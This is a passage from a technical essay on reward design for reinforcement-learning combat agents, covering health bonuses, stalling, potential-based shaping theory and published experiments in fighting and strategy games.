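With a health weight of w = 0.5, avoiding the fight gives a higher expected reward whenever the agent's chance of winning, p, is below 22%. This threshold rises to 67% at w = 2 and 100% at w = 4, where running away earns the same reward as a certain win with half health left. If a timeout counts as a draw worth 0 plus the bonus, the threshold at w = 0.5 is 67%, compared with 50% for a draw without the bonus.

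Even the threshold of 22% can hinder learning, because nearly every agent starts below it. An agent that learns to avoid fights while it is weak gets little of the practice that would make fighting worthwhile. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* discusses the same problem in driving, where a heavy penalty for collisions can correctly teach a bad driver to stay parked. It suggests starting from a competent policy, or starting with a lighter penalty and raising it to its proper value as the driving improves.

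Agents can learn to avoid combat even without a bonus for health. In *TABX*, a simulator for battles between teams (Lee, Oh and Lee, 2026), agents receive the change in their team's average health minus the change in the enemy's, plus 1 for a win or −1 for a loss at the end. Lee and colleagues observe that the penalty for losing often makes agents avoid combat. To counter this, they award the win to the team with the higher average health when time runs out, and the agents' team loses if the two are equal.

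The rule greatly changes the incentive to fight. Assume that the winner of a fight keeps half its health. Fighting then has an expected reward of 1.5p − 1.5(1 − p) = 3p − 1.5. If a match in which no one lands a hit were a draw worth 0, the agents should fight only when p is above 50%. Counting it as a loss lowers that threshold to 17%. A very weak team still does better by staying away, because it loses either way but avoids the extra penalty for lost health. The rule also lets a team win by landing one good hit and then running until time runs out.

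Other designers have dealt with the problem in different ways:

- *Learning when to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks* (2018) subtracts 0.01 for every step an agent spends outside combat. Its final reward adds three times the agent's remaining health after a win, and also lists the same amount as a penalty. The wording is terse, but the penalty seems meant for agents that end a battle healthy without having won it.
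- *Growing Action Spaces* counts ties and timeouts as losses and pays nothing for the agent's own health, so keeping away earns exactly zero.
- Chen, Yu and Komiyama (2026), in *AlphaDefect*, set a limit based on progress in some of their evaluations. The agent loses a fight after 20 turns in a row in which no enemy dies and the enemies' total health reaches no new low.

The limit based on progress targets stalling most directly because it doesn't affect long but active fights. Time penalties are cruder, and if they are large enough, an agent that expects to lose may score higher by losing quickly. Stalling happens in practice. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive NPC Behavior in Multi-Agent Combat Games* (2026) describes both sides backing away from each other without fighting, and later sections cover other cases.

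### Health that carries over to the next battle

The best argument for a health bonus is that the agent will need the health later. A good test of this argument is Slay the Spire 2, a single-player card game in which a character climbs through three acts of battles and a single defeat ends the run. *DemoEvolve* (2026) points out that health persists between encounters, so a card played in one fight can affect survival many floors later.

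In such a game the defence is sound, and it also settles what the weight should be. Let V(h) be the chance of winning the rest of the run after leaving the current battle with health h. A win is then worth V(h) and a loss is worth nothing. If V is roughly a straight line, this is the familiar bonus with L = 0 and

- B = V(0), the chance of winning from here when barely alive
- w = V(1) − V(0), the amount that full health adds to that chance

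Suppose a hard boss comes next, and full health raises the chance of winning the run from 20% to 60%. Then B = 0.2 and w = 0.4, so the bonus for full health should be twice the reward for a bare win. Plan B wins the run 36% of the time and plan A only 25%, so the cautious agent is right to choose plan B. If the remaining battles are easy, and full health raises the chance from 85% to 95%, w should be only 12% of B. Plan A is then better, winning the run 78% of the time compared with 65% for plan B. The weight w should be zero if the character heals completely between battles or the current battle is the last.

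No constant weight can be right in all these situations. V is also rarely linear in health. If the next boss reliably takes 40% of the health bar, leaving the current fight with 50% health instead of 30% may decide the run, while leaving with 80% instead of 60% hardly matters. Preserving health can also mean giving up other things the player needs. At a rest site, the player must choose between recovering health and upgrading a card, and many of the relics that give permanent advantages come from dangerous elite fights. An agent with too large a bonus for health would rest too often and avoid fights it needs.

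The cleanest solution is to train on whole runs and reward the final result, so that the agent learns the value of health through its estimate of future reward. Chen and colleagues come close to this. In full runs, they reward their agent for progress and victory, without discounting, and give it nothing for health. They also train it on single practice fights, which end before remaining health can affect later fights. In these, the agent receives 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, plus the change in health as a fraction of the maximum. They leave out the health term when a practice episode consists of the two bosses that end the game. This follows the argument above, which recommends rewarding health only when the training episode ends before its consequences appear.

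The weight in those practice fights is half of B + L, just under the ratio of 0.53 at which plan B overtakes plan A. An agent that starts with full health would earn −0.02 from plan A and −0.04 from plan B, ignoring the additional rewards for boss fights and for damage in lost fights. At this weight, health matters a good deal, but not quite enough for the agent to accept a win rate 20 points lower in exchange for more of it.

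The finished agents won between 62% and 77% of runs at the game's highest difficulty, depending on the character, without search during play. This is strong evidence that an agent can learn to manage health over hundreds of decisions without a health reward in its full runs. The practice fights may not have been essential. When Chen and colleagues removed them late in one character's training, the win rate changed by less than a percentage point, which could easily be due to chance. Because the test removed the fights entirely, it does not isolate the effect of their health term.

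Chen and Xie (2026), in *Zero-Search Reinforcement Learning for Slay the Spire 2 with Failure-Driven Restarts*, kept a health term across the whole run, in the potential-based form that the next section explains. They explicitly do not claim that the policy that maximizes their complete reward also maximizes the win rate. They also trained the network to predict how much health would remain at the end of each combat, which encourages the network to represent health without rewarding the agent for it. Their agents won about 8% of runs on an earlier version of the game, but the two systems differ in too many ways for their win rates to show which treatment of health is better.

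Another way to value health for its later use is to multiply other rewards by it. Black and Darken (2024), in *Localized Observation Abstraction Using Piecewise Linear Spatial Decay for Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on a war game in which units fight and occupy cities. Their reward multiplies every gain in score by the share of its original strength that the agent's side still has, so a gain of 100 earns 60 for an army at 60% strength. Strength is then valuable only while the agent can still gain score. They found that adding 25 points at the end of the game, whatever the result, discouraged units from moving into the enemy's range on the last turn.

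For StarCraft armies, total health is a poor guide to how well the survivors can fight. Five marines with 8 hit points each have the same total health as one unhurt marine with 40, so COMA's bonus is 40 in both cases. But a wounded marine shoots as well as a healthy one, so the group of five has five times the firepower. A designer who wanted to prepare an army for its next battle would have to count living units as well as their health.

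### The cap in *Growing Action Spaces*

A common safeguard is to cap the extra rewards so that their total never exceeds the reward for winning. *Growing Action Spaces* gives at most 5 for damage and kills together, and 8 for victory. Winning requires killing every enemy, so an agent receives 13 for every win and less than 5 for every loss. If the agent knew how each plan would end, it would always choose to win.

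Most choices in a battle are between chances, however, and there the cap is much weaker. Suppose one plan wins half the time but inflicts no damage when it fails. Its expected reward is 6.5. Another plan wins only 30% of the time, but its defeats destroy nine tenths of the enemy army and pay 4.5 each:

0.3 × 13 + 0.7 × 4.5 = 7.05

The agent should choose the plan that wins less often. In the extreme case, it should prefer a certain defeat that leaves one enemy standing to a gamble with a 35% chance of victory and a 65% chance of defeat without doing any damage. It would be indifferent between the two if the chance of victory were about 38%.

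By the same steps as before, if the best achievable win rate is p*, the best policy under this reward wins at least (13p* − 5)/8 of its battles. This guarantees an 84% win rate when p* is 90%, but only 19% when p* is 50%, and nothing when p* is below 38%. The cap therefore protects least in hard battles, where designers also have the most reason to add rewards for damage and kills.

In the *Growing Action Spaces* experiments, the enemy waits in a defensive position, so a coordinated attack from several sides is a viable alternative to a head-on charge. Agents trained with one of the comparison methods typically charged head-on in the scenarios where that method learned poorly. A charge earns points for damage even when it fails, but it is also easier to learn. Agents trained with the paper's main method learned to surround the enemy under the same reward, so the reward did not prevent good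 tactics.

The default reward function in *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019) also rewards damage, kills and victory, while the benchmark's stated goal is to maximise the win rate. The same reasoning applies, and the indifference point depends on the values chosen for each event.

Raising the reward for victory reduces the problem. With 95 points for winning instead of 8, the indifference point falls from 38% to 5%. Chen and colleagues went further with the Defect, the first character they trained in Slay the Spire 2. Under their original scheme, a run that ended at the last boss had already earned about 3 of the 7 points for a complete victory. Partway through training, they began granting the rewards for progress, in full, only if the agent won the run. A failed run then earned nothing for how far it got. Since every victory earns about the same reward, maximizing expected reward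 becomes nearly the same as maximizing the chance of winning. However, the agent gets much less feedback from its defeats, so the change suits an agent that already wins some of its runs.

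## When added rewards leave the best policy unchanged

Designers can give an agent extra feedback without assigning a value to health by adding rewards of a particular mathematical form. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that these rewards leave the best policy unchanged. Many published health rewards resemble this form, but a health-weighted terminal bonus adds the quantity that must be zero for the proof to hold in a match that ends.

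### The theorem and the circling bicycle

In lecture slides on the theorem, Klassen (2016) introduces the problem with an agent that Randløv and Alstrøm trained in 1998 to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because part of each lap earned the reward.

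Klassen reduces this to a short row of states. The agent loses 1 point for every step and earns 100 for reaching the goal. A designer who wants faster learning adds 3 points for each step toward the goal. A step forward now earns 2 points and a step back still loses 1, so the agent gains a point every time it goes forward and back. Its best policy is to keep doing this and never reach the goal.

The cure is to charge for the step back whatever the step forward paid. The designer gives each state s a score Φ(s), the *potential function*, and adds the following reward whenever the agent moves from s to s′:

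F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If Φ rises by 3 with each step towards the goal and γ = 1, the agent gains an extra 3 points for a step forward and loses an extra 3 for a step back. Going forward and back therefore loses it 2 points in total, as it did before the designer added the reward.

By the theorem, adding F preserves the set of optimal policies for any function Φ, so a health potential can be a straight line or a curve like OpenAI Five's.

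Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other change to the rewards, apart from multiplying them all by a positive number, may lead to a worse policy unless the designer knows more about the task. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, warns that this does not prove every useful shaping reward must have the potential-based form. In the duel without randomness from the previous section, for example, a bonus paid only for winning still leaves the agent with a winning policy. The designer has to know something about the game to be sure that bonus is safe, which isn't necessary with a potential-based reward.

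### Why the added rewards cancel

Take a match of T steps that passes through the states s₀, s₁, and so on up to s_T. With discounting, the added rewards sum to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(T−1)[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_(T−1))]

The potential of every state between the first and the last appears twice, with opposite signs. The first bracket contains γΦ(s₁), for instance, and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁). Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum, and all that remains of it is

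γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The agent cannot influence Φ(s₀), because the match starts in s₀ whatever the agent does. Suppose for now that the task never ends, that γ is below 1, and that Φ stays within fixed limits. Then γ^T Φ(s_T) shrinks towards zero as T grows. The added rewards therefore subtract Φ(s₀) from every policy's return, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

The argument also holds from the middle of the task. From any state s, the added rewards lower the expected return of every available action by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action stays the same. As Bahrpeyma points out, single steps around a loop may still earn positive added rewards, but no policy can raise its total added reward by going around the loop.

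Klassen notes that the result applies to every policy, including bad ones. A policy that falls 0.05 short of the best return on the original task also falls 0.05 short with the added rewards. This is useful because trained agents are rarely optimal.

Shaping rewards can help an agent learn even though they cancel. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) explains why for agents that keep a table of the return they expect from each action in each state. An agent that receives the shaping rewards makes the same updates as an agent without them whose estimates start higher by Φ(s). The potential therefore works as a first guess that experience gradually corrects. Bahrpeyma cautions that the equivalence does not automatically extend to neural networks or to every rule for choosing actions.

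The ideal potential Φ(s) is the highest return the agent can expect from s. With this potential, the best action in each state has an average shaped reward of zero, and every worse action has a negative one. In a duel with a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and no discounting, the ideal potential is the chance of winning under the best policy. A lead in health is a rough substitute for that chance.

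Potential-based shaping can help the policy gradient method described in the first section while the method's estimates of return are still poor, but the benefit fades as they improve. The method learns from the difference between the return after each state and its estimate of that return. Shaping lowers the return by Φ(s), and once the estimate has adjusted, it is lower by Φ(s) too, so the difference is the same as without shaping. Shaping matters most when the algorithm cuts matches into short stretches and relies on the estimates for everything after the cut.

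### What is left when the match ends

Combat matches end, so the final term γ^T Φ(s_T) need not be zero. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, showed that this term can reverse the agent's preferences. In his example, the agent chooses between two endings, one with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, the other with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a starting state with a potential of zero, the shaped rewards are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ. An agent maximizing the shaped reward should pick the ending with a reward of 0 whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1, which includes practically every discount factor in use.

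Grześ solves this by setting the potential to zero in whatever state ends the episode. He had earlier proposed setting the shaping reward for the last step to zero, but that fails because the states just before the two endings can also have different potentials. The rule also applies when a match ends because time runs out. The final state then needs a potential of zero, even if the same state keeps its ordinary potential in a match that continues. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) extends the rule to training episodes that the software cuts off after a fixed number of steps.

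Now suppose a designer uses remaining health as the potential, Φ = w·h, with γ = 1, and forgets to set it to zero at the end. A fighter starts with full health, so the shaping rewards add up to

w·h_T − w

where h_T is the agent's health when the match ends. Apart from the constant w, this is the health-weighted terminal bonus, in the variant paid however the match ends. The bonus is the leftover that Grześ's rule removes. It therefore changes the task by giving final health a value of its own, and that is how the agent in the previous section came to prefer plan B.

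If the potential is zero at the end, no choice of potential for the earlier states can reproduce the health bonus. The shaping reward for the last step is then −Φ(s_(T−1)), which is the same for every ending the agent can reach from that state, whereas the bonus is larger for endings with more health. Restricting the bonus to wins doesn't remove this difference, although it does limit how many wins the agent should give up, as the previous section showed.

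In battles between teams, several agents learn at once, and the best policy for each depends on what the others do. The theorem's counterpart for this case says that potential-based shaping preserves *Nash equilibria*, combinations of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. But Grześ shows that a leftover at the end can create new equilibria. His example is a game for two cooperating agents with three endings, worth 10, −10 and 9. The agents do not normally settle on −10, because one of them can always steer towards something better. A leftover of 21 at that ending alone would raise its value to 11 and make it the best of the three.

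### Health differences pay the bonus in instalments

Many designers reward changes in health during the fight, which looks closer to the form the theorem requires. Let Φ be the agent's *margin*, its own health minus its opponent's, as fractions of a full bar. The usual reward is the plain change in margin, Φ(s′) − Φ(s). Without discounting, these rewards sum to the final margin minus the starting margin. In an even fight the starting margin is zero, so the agent receives a terminal health bonus spread over the fight. The earlier sums for the Blade & Soul duels and the five-marine battle are examples.

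The table shows a short fight with γ = 1. The last column uses the same potential but sets it to zero when the match ends.

| Margin before and after the step | Plain change | Zero potential at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.3 to 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 to 0.7, and the match ends | 0.1 | −0.6 |
| Total | 0.7 | 0 |

The two rewards are identical until the last step, so the agent gets the same early feedback from both. At the last step, the potential-based version subtracts everything it has added. With the plain version, the agent keeps 0.7, and would have kept less after a narrower win.

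Even the plain version telescopes only if it counts recovery as well as damage. If a designer rewards damage to the enemy but doesn't penalize the agent when the enemy heals, the agent can earn the same points repeatedly. A later section describes such a cycle with regenerating shields.

Discounting introduces another difference, because the plain change lacks the factor γ in front of Φ(s′):

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

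Summed over a match and rearranged, the plain changes come to

γ^(T−1) Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ)[Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + … + γ^(T−2) Φ(s_(T−1))]

The first term is a terminal bonus for the final margin, discounted like any other reward on the last step. The part in brackets adds a reward at every intermediate step equal to 1 − γ times the agent's current lead, which is negative when the agent is behind. If two matches end with the same margin, the agent receives more reward in the one where it led for longer.

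The effect can be large. The next table compares three imaginary one-minute matches that end when time runs out. It uses the Blade & Soul settings, with a full health bar worth 10 points, ten decisions a second and γ = 0.995, and leaves out the reward for the result. The lead is 40% of a health bar in each match, and which player holds it changes only one second after the start or one second before the end.

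| Course of the match | Plain change, undiscounted | Plain change, discounted | Potential-based, zero at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the lead early and keeps it | 4.00 | 3.80 | 0 |
| Takes the lead at the end | 4.00 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Takes the lead early and loses it at the end | 0 | 3.60 | 0 |

With discounting, the agent earns about 17 times as much for a lead it loses at the end as for one it gains at the end. The win reward has the opposite effect, but it is also heavily discounted at the start of the match.

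A steeper discount can make reckless attacks look good. Suppose damage dealt and taken have equal weights, and a strike removes 10% of the opponent's health now but leads to a counterattack that removes 50% of the agent's health five seconds later. Without discounting, the exchange is worth −0.40. With FightLadder's default γ of 0.94 and 7.5 decisions a second, the later damage counts for only about a tenth as much, and the exchange is worth about +0.05.

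Putting γ back in front of Φ(s′) removes the interest. An agent that leads by half a health bar now pays 0.03 for every step it holds the lead, and over the whole match these charges and the final repayment cancel what it earned. Müller and Kudenko point out an awkward side effect. When the potential is positive, a small improvement earns a negative shaping reward if it is below

(1 − γ)/γ × Φ(s)

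At a lead of half a health bar and γ = 0.94, any hit that removes less than 3.2% of the opponent's health earns a negative added reward. The reward is still correct in the theorem's sense, because standing still would earn even less. But an agent whose estimates start at zero may respond to the negative reward by switching to actions it has not tried yet.

Müller and Kudenko show how much the starting estimates can matter. They gave an agent the ideal potential in a maze-like 25-by-25 grid. When all its estimates started at 1 or at −1, it had not learned the route after 100,000 steps. When they started at 0, it learned quickly but took longer to become steady, and starting at 0.01 fixed this. They suggest adding a constant to the potential to get the same benefit without changing the estimates. The constant must not apply to terminal states, so it can make every ending look attractive or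 every ending look bad. They therefore consider the method less suitable for short episodes and for tasks where the difference between endings matters, and fighting games have both properties.

### How far back a final reward reaches

The discount factor γ applies to each decision, so its effect in seconds depends on how often the agent decides. A reward n decisions away keeps a fraction γ^n of its value. With the FightLadder defaults that Nguyen and colleagues list, γ is 0.94 and the agent makes 75 decisions in ten seconds, so a reward ten seconds away keeps about 1% of its value (0.94^75 ≈ 0.01). The table compares these defaults with the Blade & Soul settings.

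| | FightLadder defaults | Blade & Soul |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions per second | 7.5 | 10 |
| Discount factor | 0.94 | 0.995 |
| Value left after 10 seconds | 1% | 61% |
| Value left after two minutes | Practically none | 0.2% |
| Time until 1% is left | 10 seconds | 92 seconds |
| Discount factor that would leave 10% after two minutes | 0.997 | 0.998 |

The last row comes from solving γ^n = 0.1 for γ. Over two minutes, the final reward keeps about 40 times as much of its value with a discount factor of 0.998 as with 0.995. A larger discount factor usually makes learning noisier, because the return then includes more events that have little to do with the current action.

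Because a final bonus fades this quickly, designers who want to know what an agent learns about health early in a match should first look at the rewards for individual hits.

The theorem also preserves only the best policy for the discounted reward, which may not be the policy that wins most often. Suppose an agent at FightLadder's settings receives 1 for a win and nothing for a loss. It should be indifferent between a guaranteed win 20 seconds away and a 1% chance of a win 10 seconds away. Potential-based shaping would not change that indifference.

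### The exact conditions

Bahrpeyma collects the conditions under which the guarantee holds. For a single learner they come to the following:

- The added reward has the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), with the same γ that discounts the agent's return.
- Nothing else about the task changes, including its original reward.
- In a task without an end, γ is below 1 and the potential stays within fixed limits.
- In a task that ends, the final potential does not depend on the agent's actions. Setting it to zero is the usual way to ensure this.
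- If the potential changes over time, each step uses the old version for the state the agent leaves and the new version for the state it enters.

OpenAI Five's shrinking rewards did not meet the last condition. In the earlier example, a hero that took damage at ten minutes and recovered at twenty had a net loss of 0.24. A potential that shrinks at the same rate would also subtract 0.24 from a healthy hero's reward over those ten minutes, because its health would be worth less. OpenAI Five scaled the changes in health but left out this deduction, so a hero that took damage and recovered ended up worse off than one that stayed healthy.

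The same condition matters when an algorithm stores experience and learns from it again. If the potential has since changed, the designer can recompute both potential terms in each stored reward with the current potential. Updating only one term breaks the cancellation. With both updated, each reward is potential-based, although the learner faces a slightly different problem each time the potential changes.

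None of these conditions implies that shaping will help. Bahrpeyma stresses that they concern the best policy for the task, and that the theorem does not describe what a neural network will learn with limited training.

### What a zero at the end costs

Setting the final potential to zero can make the reward for the winning step negative. Suppose a win pays 1 and the potential is twice the health margin. An agent that leads by 0.8 before the winning blow receives 1 − 1.6 = −0.6 for landing it. The rewards over the whole match still add up to the right total, but early in training the agent may learn to avoid finishing the fight.

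A smaller potential prevents this. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) keep the potential below 0.9 in robot tasks where reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, so the final reward stays positive. They train the potential on a model's labels for which of two images is closer to the goal. They use small, cheap models that make more mistakes, and rely on the theorem to ensure that wrong labels only slow learning. The same reasoning would apply to a crude health potential in a combat game.

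Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping*, raise a more basic objection. They consider tasks in which only reaching the goal earns a reward. If the potential is zero at the end, every unsuccessful episode from the same start has the same return, however close the agent came, so the shaping gives no lasting push towards the goal. The beginner who loses every duel gets the same total return from a narrow defeat as from a crushing one. Once its estimates have adjusted for the first guess, the shaping gives it no reason to prefer narrow defeats.

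Cipollone and colleagues therefore keep non-zero potentials at the end on purpose, even though this can change the best policy. To recover the best policy for the original task, they train two learners on the same experience. The first chooses all the actions and learns from the shaped reward, while the second learns from the original reward alone. They prove that the second learner converges to the original task's best policy.

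In a duel, an agent trained with a health bonus would play the matches. A second agent would learn from those matches with rewards only for wins and losses, and the designer would use that second agent. This lets the bonus guide exploration without determining how the final agent trades off health against winning.

The method's proof assumes an *off-policy* algorithm, which can learn about one policy from actions that another policy chose. It also assumes that the acting learner keeps trying every action with some probability. PPO, the policy gradient algorithm that Nguyen and colleagues used, doesn't meet the first requirement because it learns from its own recent play. In practice, the health bonus may also make the acting agent timid. The silent learner would then see few of the aggressive fights it needs to learn from, and might learn too slowly to be useful even if it would eventually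 converge.

### Fading the guidance out

Another approach is to let advice bias the agent early in training and then remove that advice. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) introduces a version called policy-invariant explicit shaping, or PIES, which accepts any advice, whether or not it fits a potential function. The agent keeps one set of estimates for the original reward and another for the advice, and chooses actions using a weighted combination of the two. The weight on the advice falls in equal steps from 1 to 0, after which the agent acts on the original reward alone.

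In a tiny grid of four squares, an agent using PIES still found the best route when its advice pointed away from the goal. With good advice, it learned faster than an agent without advice, slightly in the tiny grid and more clearly in a larger grid and a pole-balancing task. In the tiny grid, removing bad advice after 5 episodes and good advice after 50 worked best. But a designer has to choose how quickly to remove the advice before knowing how good it is, and it is often unclear whether health is good advice in a particular game.

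Behboudian and colleagues developed PIES after finding a flaw in an earlier method that turned arbitrary advice into a changing potential. The earlier method's published proof used the potential from the start of training to correct the agent's estimates, when it should have used the current one, so bad advice could permanently mislead the agent. When they corrected the error, the guarantee held, but good advice no longer sped up learning and in one test slowed it down. The guarantee is of little use if the added rewards no longer speed up learning, which is why designers add them.

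The argument for PIES does not apply to FightLadder's default settings, which reduce the health rewards during training but never to zero. Reducing them to zero would leave no permanent effect on the task, provided the agent then trained long enough to unlearn any habits it had picked up from them.

Removing an added reward during training can also be harmful. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, tested a variant of PIES on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which points are very rare. Their agents received an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, and the variant reduced it to zero by the middle of training. The agents did well at first, got rapidly worse as the halfway point approached, and never recovered. A combat agent that already wins regularly may depend less on its health reward, so removing it may not cause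 the same decline, but the result is a reason to be careful about when to remove it.

### Repaying or correcting the bonus

In *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024) let the agent collect arbitrary bonuses during an episode, then subtracted them all on the last step. This preserved the best policy in small grid tasks and sometimes sped up training. Because later rewards are discounted, the deduction has to be larger than the original bonus. A 1-point bonus requires a deduction of about 104 points ten seconds later at FightLadder's settings, and about 410 points two minutes later at the Blade & Soul settings. The 2025 paper found that in Montezuma's Revenge these deductions grew so large that the agents never scored, although it ran each version only once.

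With a health-weighted terminal bonus, the method adds and subtracts the same amount on the final step, so the agent receives no net bonus. A more general version spreads the deductions over later steps, but this does not help because there are no later steps. Methods that offset added rewards with deductions can therefore make a terminal bonus harmless only by cancelling it.

The 2025 paper instead proposes action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping (ADOPS), which adjusts a bonus only when it would otherwise change which action looks best. To check this, the agent keeps separate estimates of future return from the original reward and from the bonus.

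Suppose a fighter wins 60% of the time if it attacks and 50% if it retreats, and its current policy is to attack. If a win earns 1 point, a loss earns 0 and there is no discounting, the expected returns from the original reward are 0.6 for attacking and 0.5 for retreating. Adding expected health bonuses of 0.1 for attacking and 0.3 for retreating brings the totals to 0.7 and 0.8, which would make retreating look better. ADOPS lowers the reward for retreating by slightly more than 0.1, so that attacking has the higher total again. If the expected bonuses were instead 0.1 and 0.15, attacking would already have the higher total and ADOPS would change nothing.

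In Montezuma's Revenge, every version of ADOPS that Forbes and colleagues tested did better than the methods based on fading or repayment. The best version, which introduced the corrections gradually because the estimates are poor early in training, also beat the uncorrected exploration bonus over 20 runs of each. This is good evidence that preserving the best policy need not reduce performance in a hard task, but it comes from one game and from a bonus for exploration. The proof also assumes that training settles only on policies that are stable against small changes. In practice the corrections depend on the estimates, so if the agent wrongly estimates that retreating wins more often, ADOPS will preserve the wrong choice.

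Even a perfect version of ADOPS would not suit every designer. To preserve the whole set of best policies, it has to keep equally good actions equal. If two tactics both win 90% of the time and one leaves the fighter with far more health, the trained agent should not prefer either. This suits a designer who added the health reward only to speed up learning. But a designer who wants healthy survivors, or who sees a clean win as better play, needs the reward to change the best policy, and has to choose a weight that sets how many wins the extra health is worth.

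## Experiments that vary the reward

A designer can calculate which policy a weight on health favours, but only training shows what an agent learns from it. A few published experiments compared how agents played after training under different rewards. Most changed several things at once, and only some involved health.

### Three fighting styles in Blade & Soul

Oh and colleagues wanted their agents to practise against varied opponents, so they trained an aggressive, a balanced and a defensive agent side by side, each fighting past versions of all three. Every agent received the basic rewards for winning and for health. They also adjusted a penalty for each step, a penalty that grows with the distance to the opponent, and the weight of the agent's own health relative to its opponent's.

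| | Aggressive | Balanced | Defensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time penalty per step | 0.008 | 0.004 | 0 |
| Own health to opponent's health | 5:5 | 5:5 | 6:4 |
| Distance penalty | 0.002 | 0.0002 | 0 |
| Average match length | 66.6 s | 91.7 s | 179.9 s |
| Wins against a baseline agent, 1,000 matches | 59.5% | 63.8% | 63.2% |
| Record against professionals | 11–1 | 5–7 | 5–5 |

The baseline agent had only the basic rewards and trained against its own past versions.

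The styles came out as the designers intended, including the defensive one, so the defensive agent's long matches are not a case of reward hacking. The long matches are also weak evidence about the effect of the health reward. With a ratio of 6:4, an exchange of blows raises the defensive agent's reward only if it deals more than 1.5 times as much damage as it takes, which should make it more careful. But it also received no penalty for taking its time or keeping its distance. Oh and colleagues do not report an agent with the 6:4 ratio and the balanced agent's two penalties, which would have separated these effects.

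The aggressive and balanced agents had the same health ratio, yet their matches differed by 25 seconds on average and their records against professionals were very different. Apart from chance, those differences must come from the time and distance penalties. The time penalty is small for each action, but it adds up because the agents act ten times a second. With the discount factor of 0.995, the aggressive agent loses 0.008/0.005 = 1.6 points in a match that never ends, as much as it would for losing 16% of its health bar. An immediate defeat subtracts 10 points, so the penalty encourages the agent to finish the fight but not to lose quickly.

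The defensive agent's matches lasted 179.9 seconds on average, and matches stop at 180. At most about one in a hundred can have ended ten seconds early, so nearly all of them ran out of time. Oh and colleagues do not explain how they scored such matches. Taking a small lead and then keeping away is a sound plan if the fighter with more health wins, but it gives up possible wins if a timeout is a draw. If the match lengths come from the tests against the baseline, the agent's 63.2% win rate in those tests suggests that timeouts did have winners.

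The records against professionals cover only 34 matches. If the aggressive and defensive agents were equally good, chance would produce a gap as large as the one between 11–1 and 5–5 about one time in 18. Two of the five professionals also chose how many matches to play against each style. In an interview, the testers said the aggressive agent succeeded partly because people need breaks between exchanges and it never gave them any. The baseline, which doesn't get tired, lost to the aggressive agent slightly less often than to the other two, which would fit that explanation.

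A further test varied the training opponents. Oh and colleagues retrained each style against only its own past versions, then had the agents fight the other two styles. The defensive agent won 56.5% of these matches, compared with 75.3% when it had trained against all three styles. The aggressive agent's win rate barely changed, at 64.7% compared with 64.8%. They attribute this to the attacker forcing a fight on any opponent, which gives it similar practice whoever it meets. By the same logic, two defensive agents give each other little practice at fighting, so the same reward can produce a much weaker agent when all the agents in training are cautious.

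Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Player Enjoyment with a Two-Tier DRL and LLM-Based Agent System*, used a similar approach in Street Fighter II to give human players varied opponents. They started with a reward for changes in health and added adjustable rewards for special moves, projectiles, distance, time in the air and match length. The resulting agents included a "defensive" type and a "coward" type. Each type had its own combination of settings, so these agents do not isolate the effect of health either.

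### Aggression and aikido in Tao Feng

A much earlier experiment changed only the weights on damage. Graepel, Herbrich and Gold, in *Learning to Fight* (2004), trained agents in Tao Feng, an Xbox fighting game, against the game's own computer-controlled fighter. They used two rewards, neither of which included anything for winning:

- **Aggressive:** 0.7 × damage dealt − 0.3 × damage taken
- **Aikido:** −0.5 × (damage dealt + damage taken)

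The aikido reward penalizes the agent as much for hurting its opponent as for getting hurt. The best possible score is zero, and the agent reached it with a combination of sidesteps and blocks that the computer-controlled fighter could not counter.

Under the aggressive reward, the result depended on how much the agent explored. The agent began with random moves, which lost about 1 point per second. With less exploration, it cut this loss to 0.2 points per second and mostly used defensive moves. With more exploration, it learned to attack after about 30,000 episodes and eventually gained 0.1 points per second with a policy that won fights.

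The less exploratory agent played defensively even though its reward gave damage dealt more than twice the weight of damage taken. It had settled on a poor policy for that reward, earning −0.2 when the aikido agent's policy, in which nobody gets hurt, would have earned zero. An observer who saw only its cautious play might have blamed an excessive weight on health, but reducing that weight further might not have helped. Graepel and colleagues do not report repeated training runs, so it is unclear how reliably more exploration fixes the problem.

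### A graded win in air combat

The closest comparison to a health-weighted terminal bonus comes from simulated air combat. Toubman (2020), in *Calculated Moves*, trained a pair of fighter jets to defeat a single opponent, using different terminal rewards. The simplest paid 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. A graded version worked as follows:

- A win paid 0.75, plus up to 0.125 for saving missiles and up to 0.125 for winning quickly.
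- A loss paid up to 0.125 for firing missiles and up to 0.125 for surviving longer.

Missiles left at the end resemble remaining health, since the agent could have used up either in winning. Even the narrowest win earned at least 0.5 more reward than any loss.

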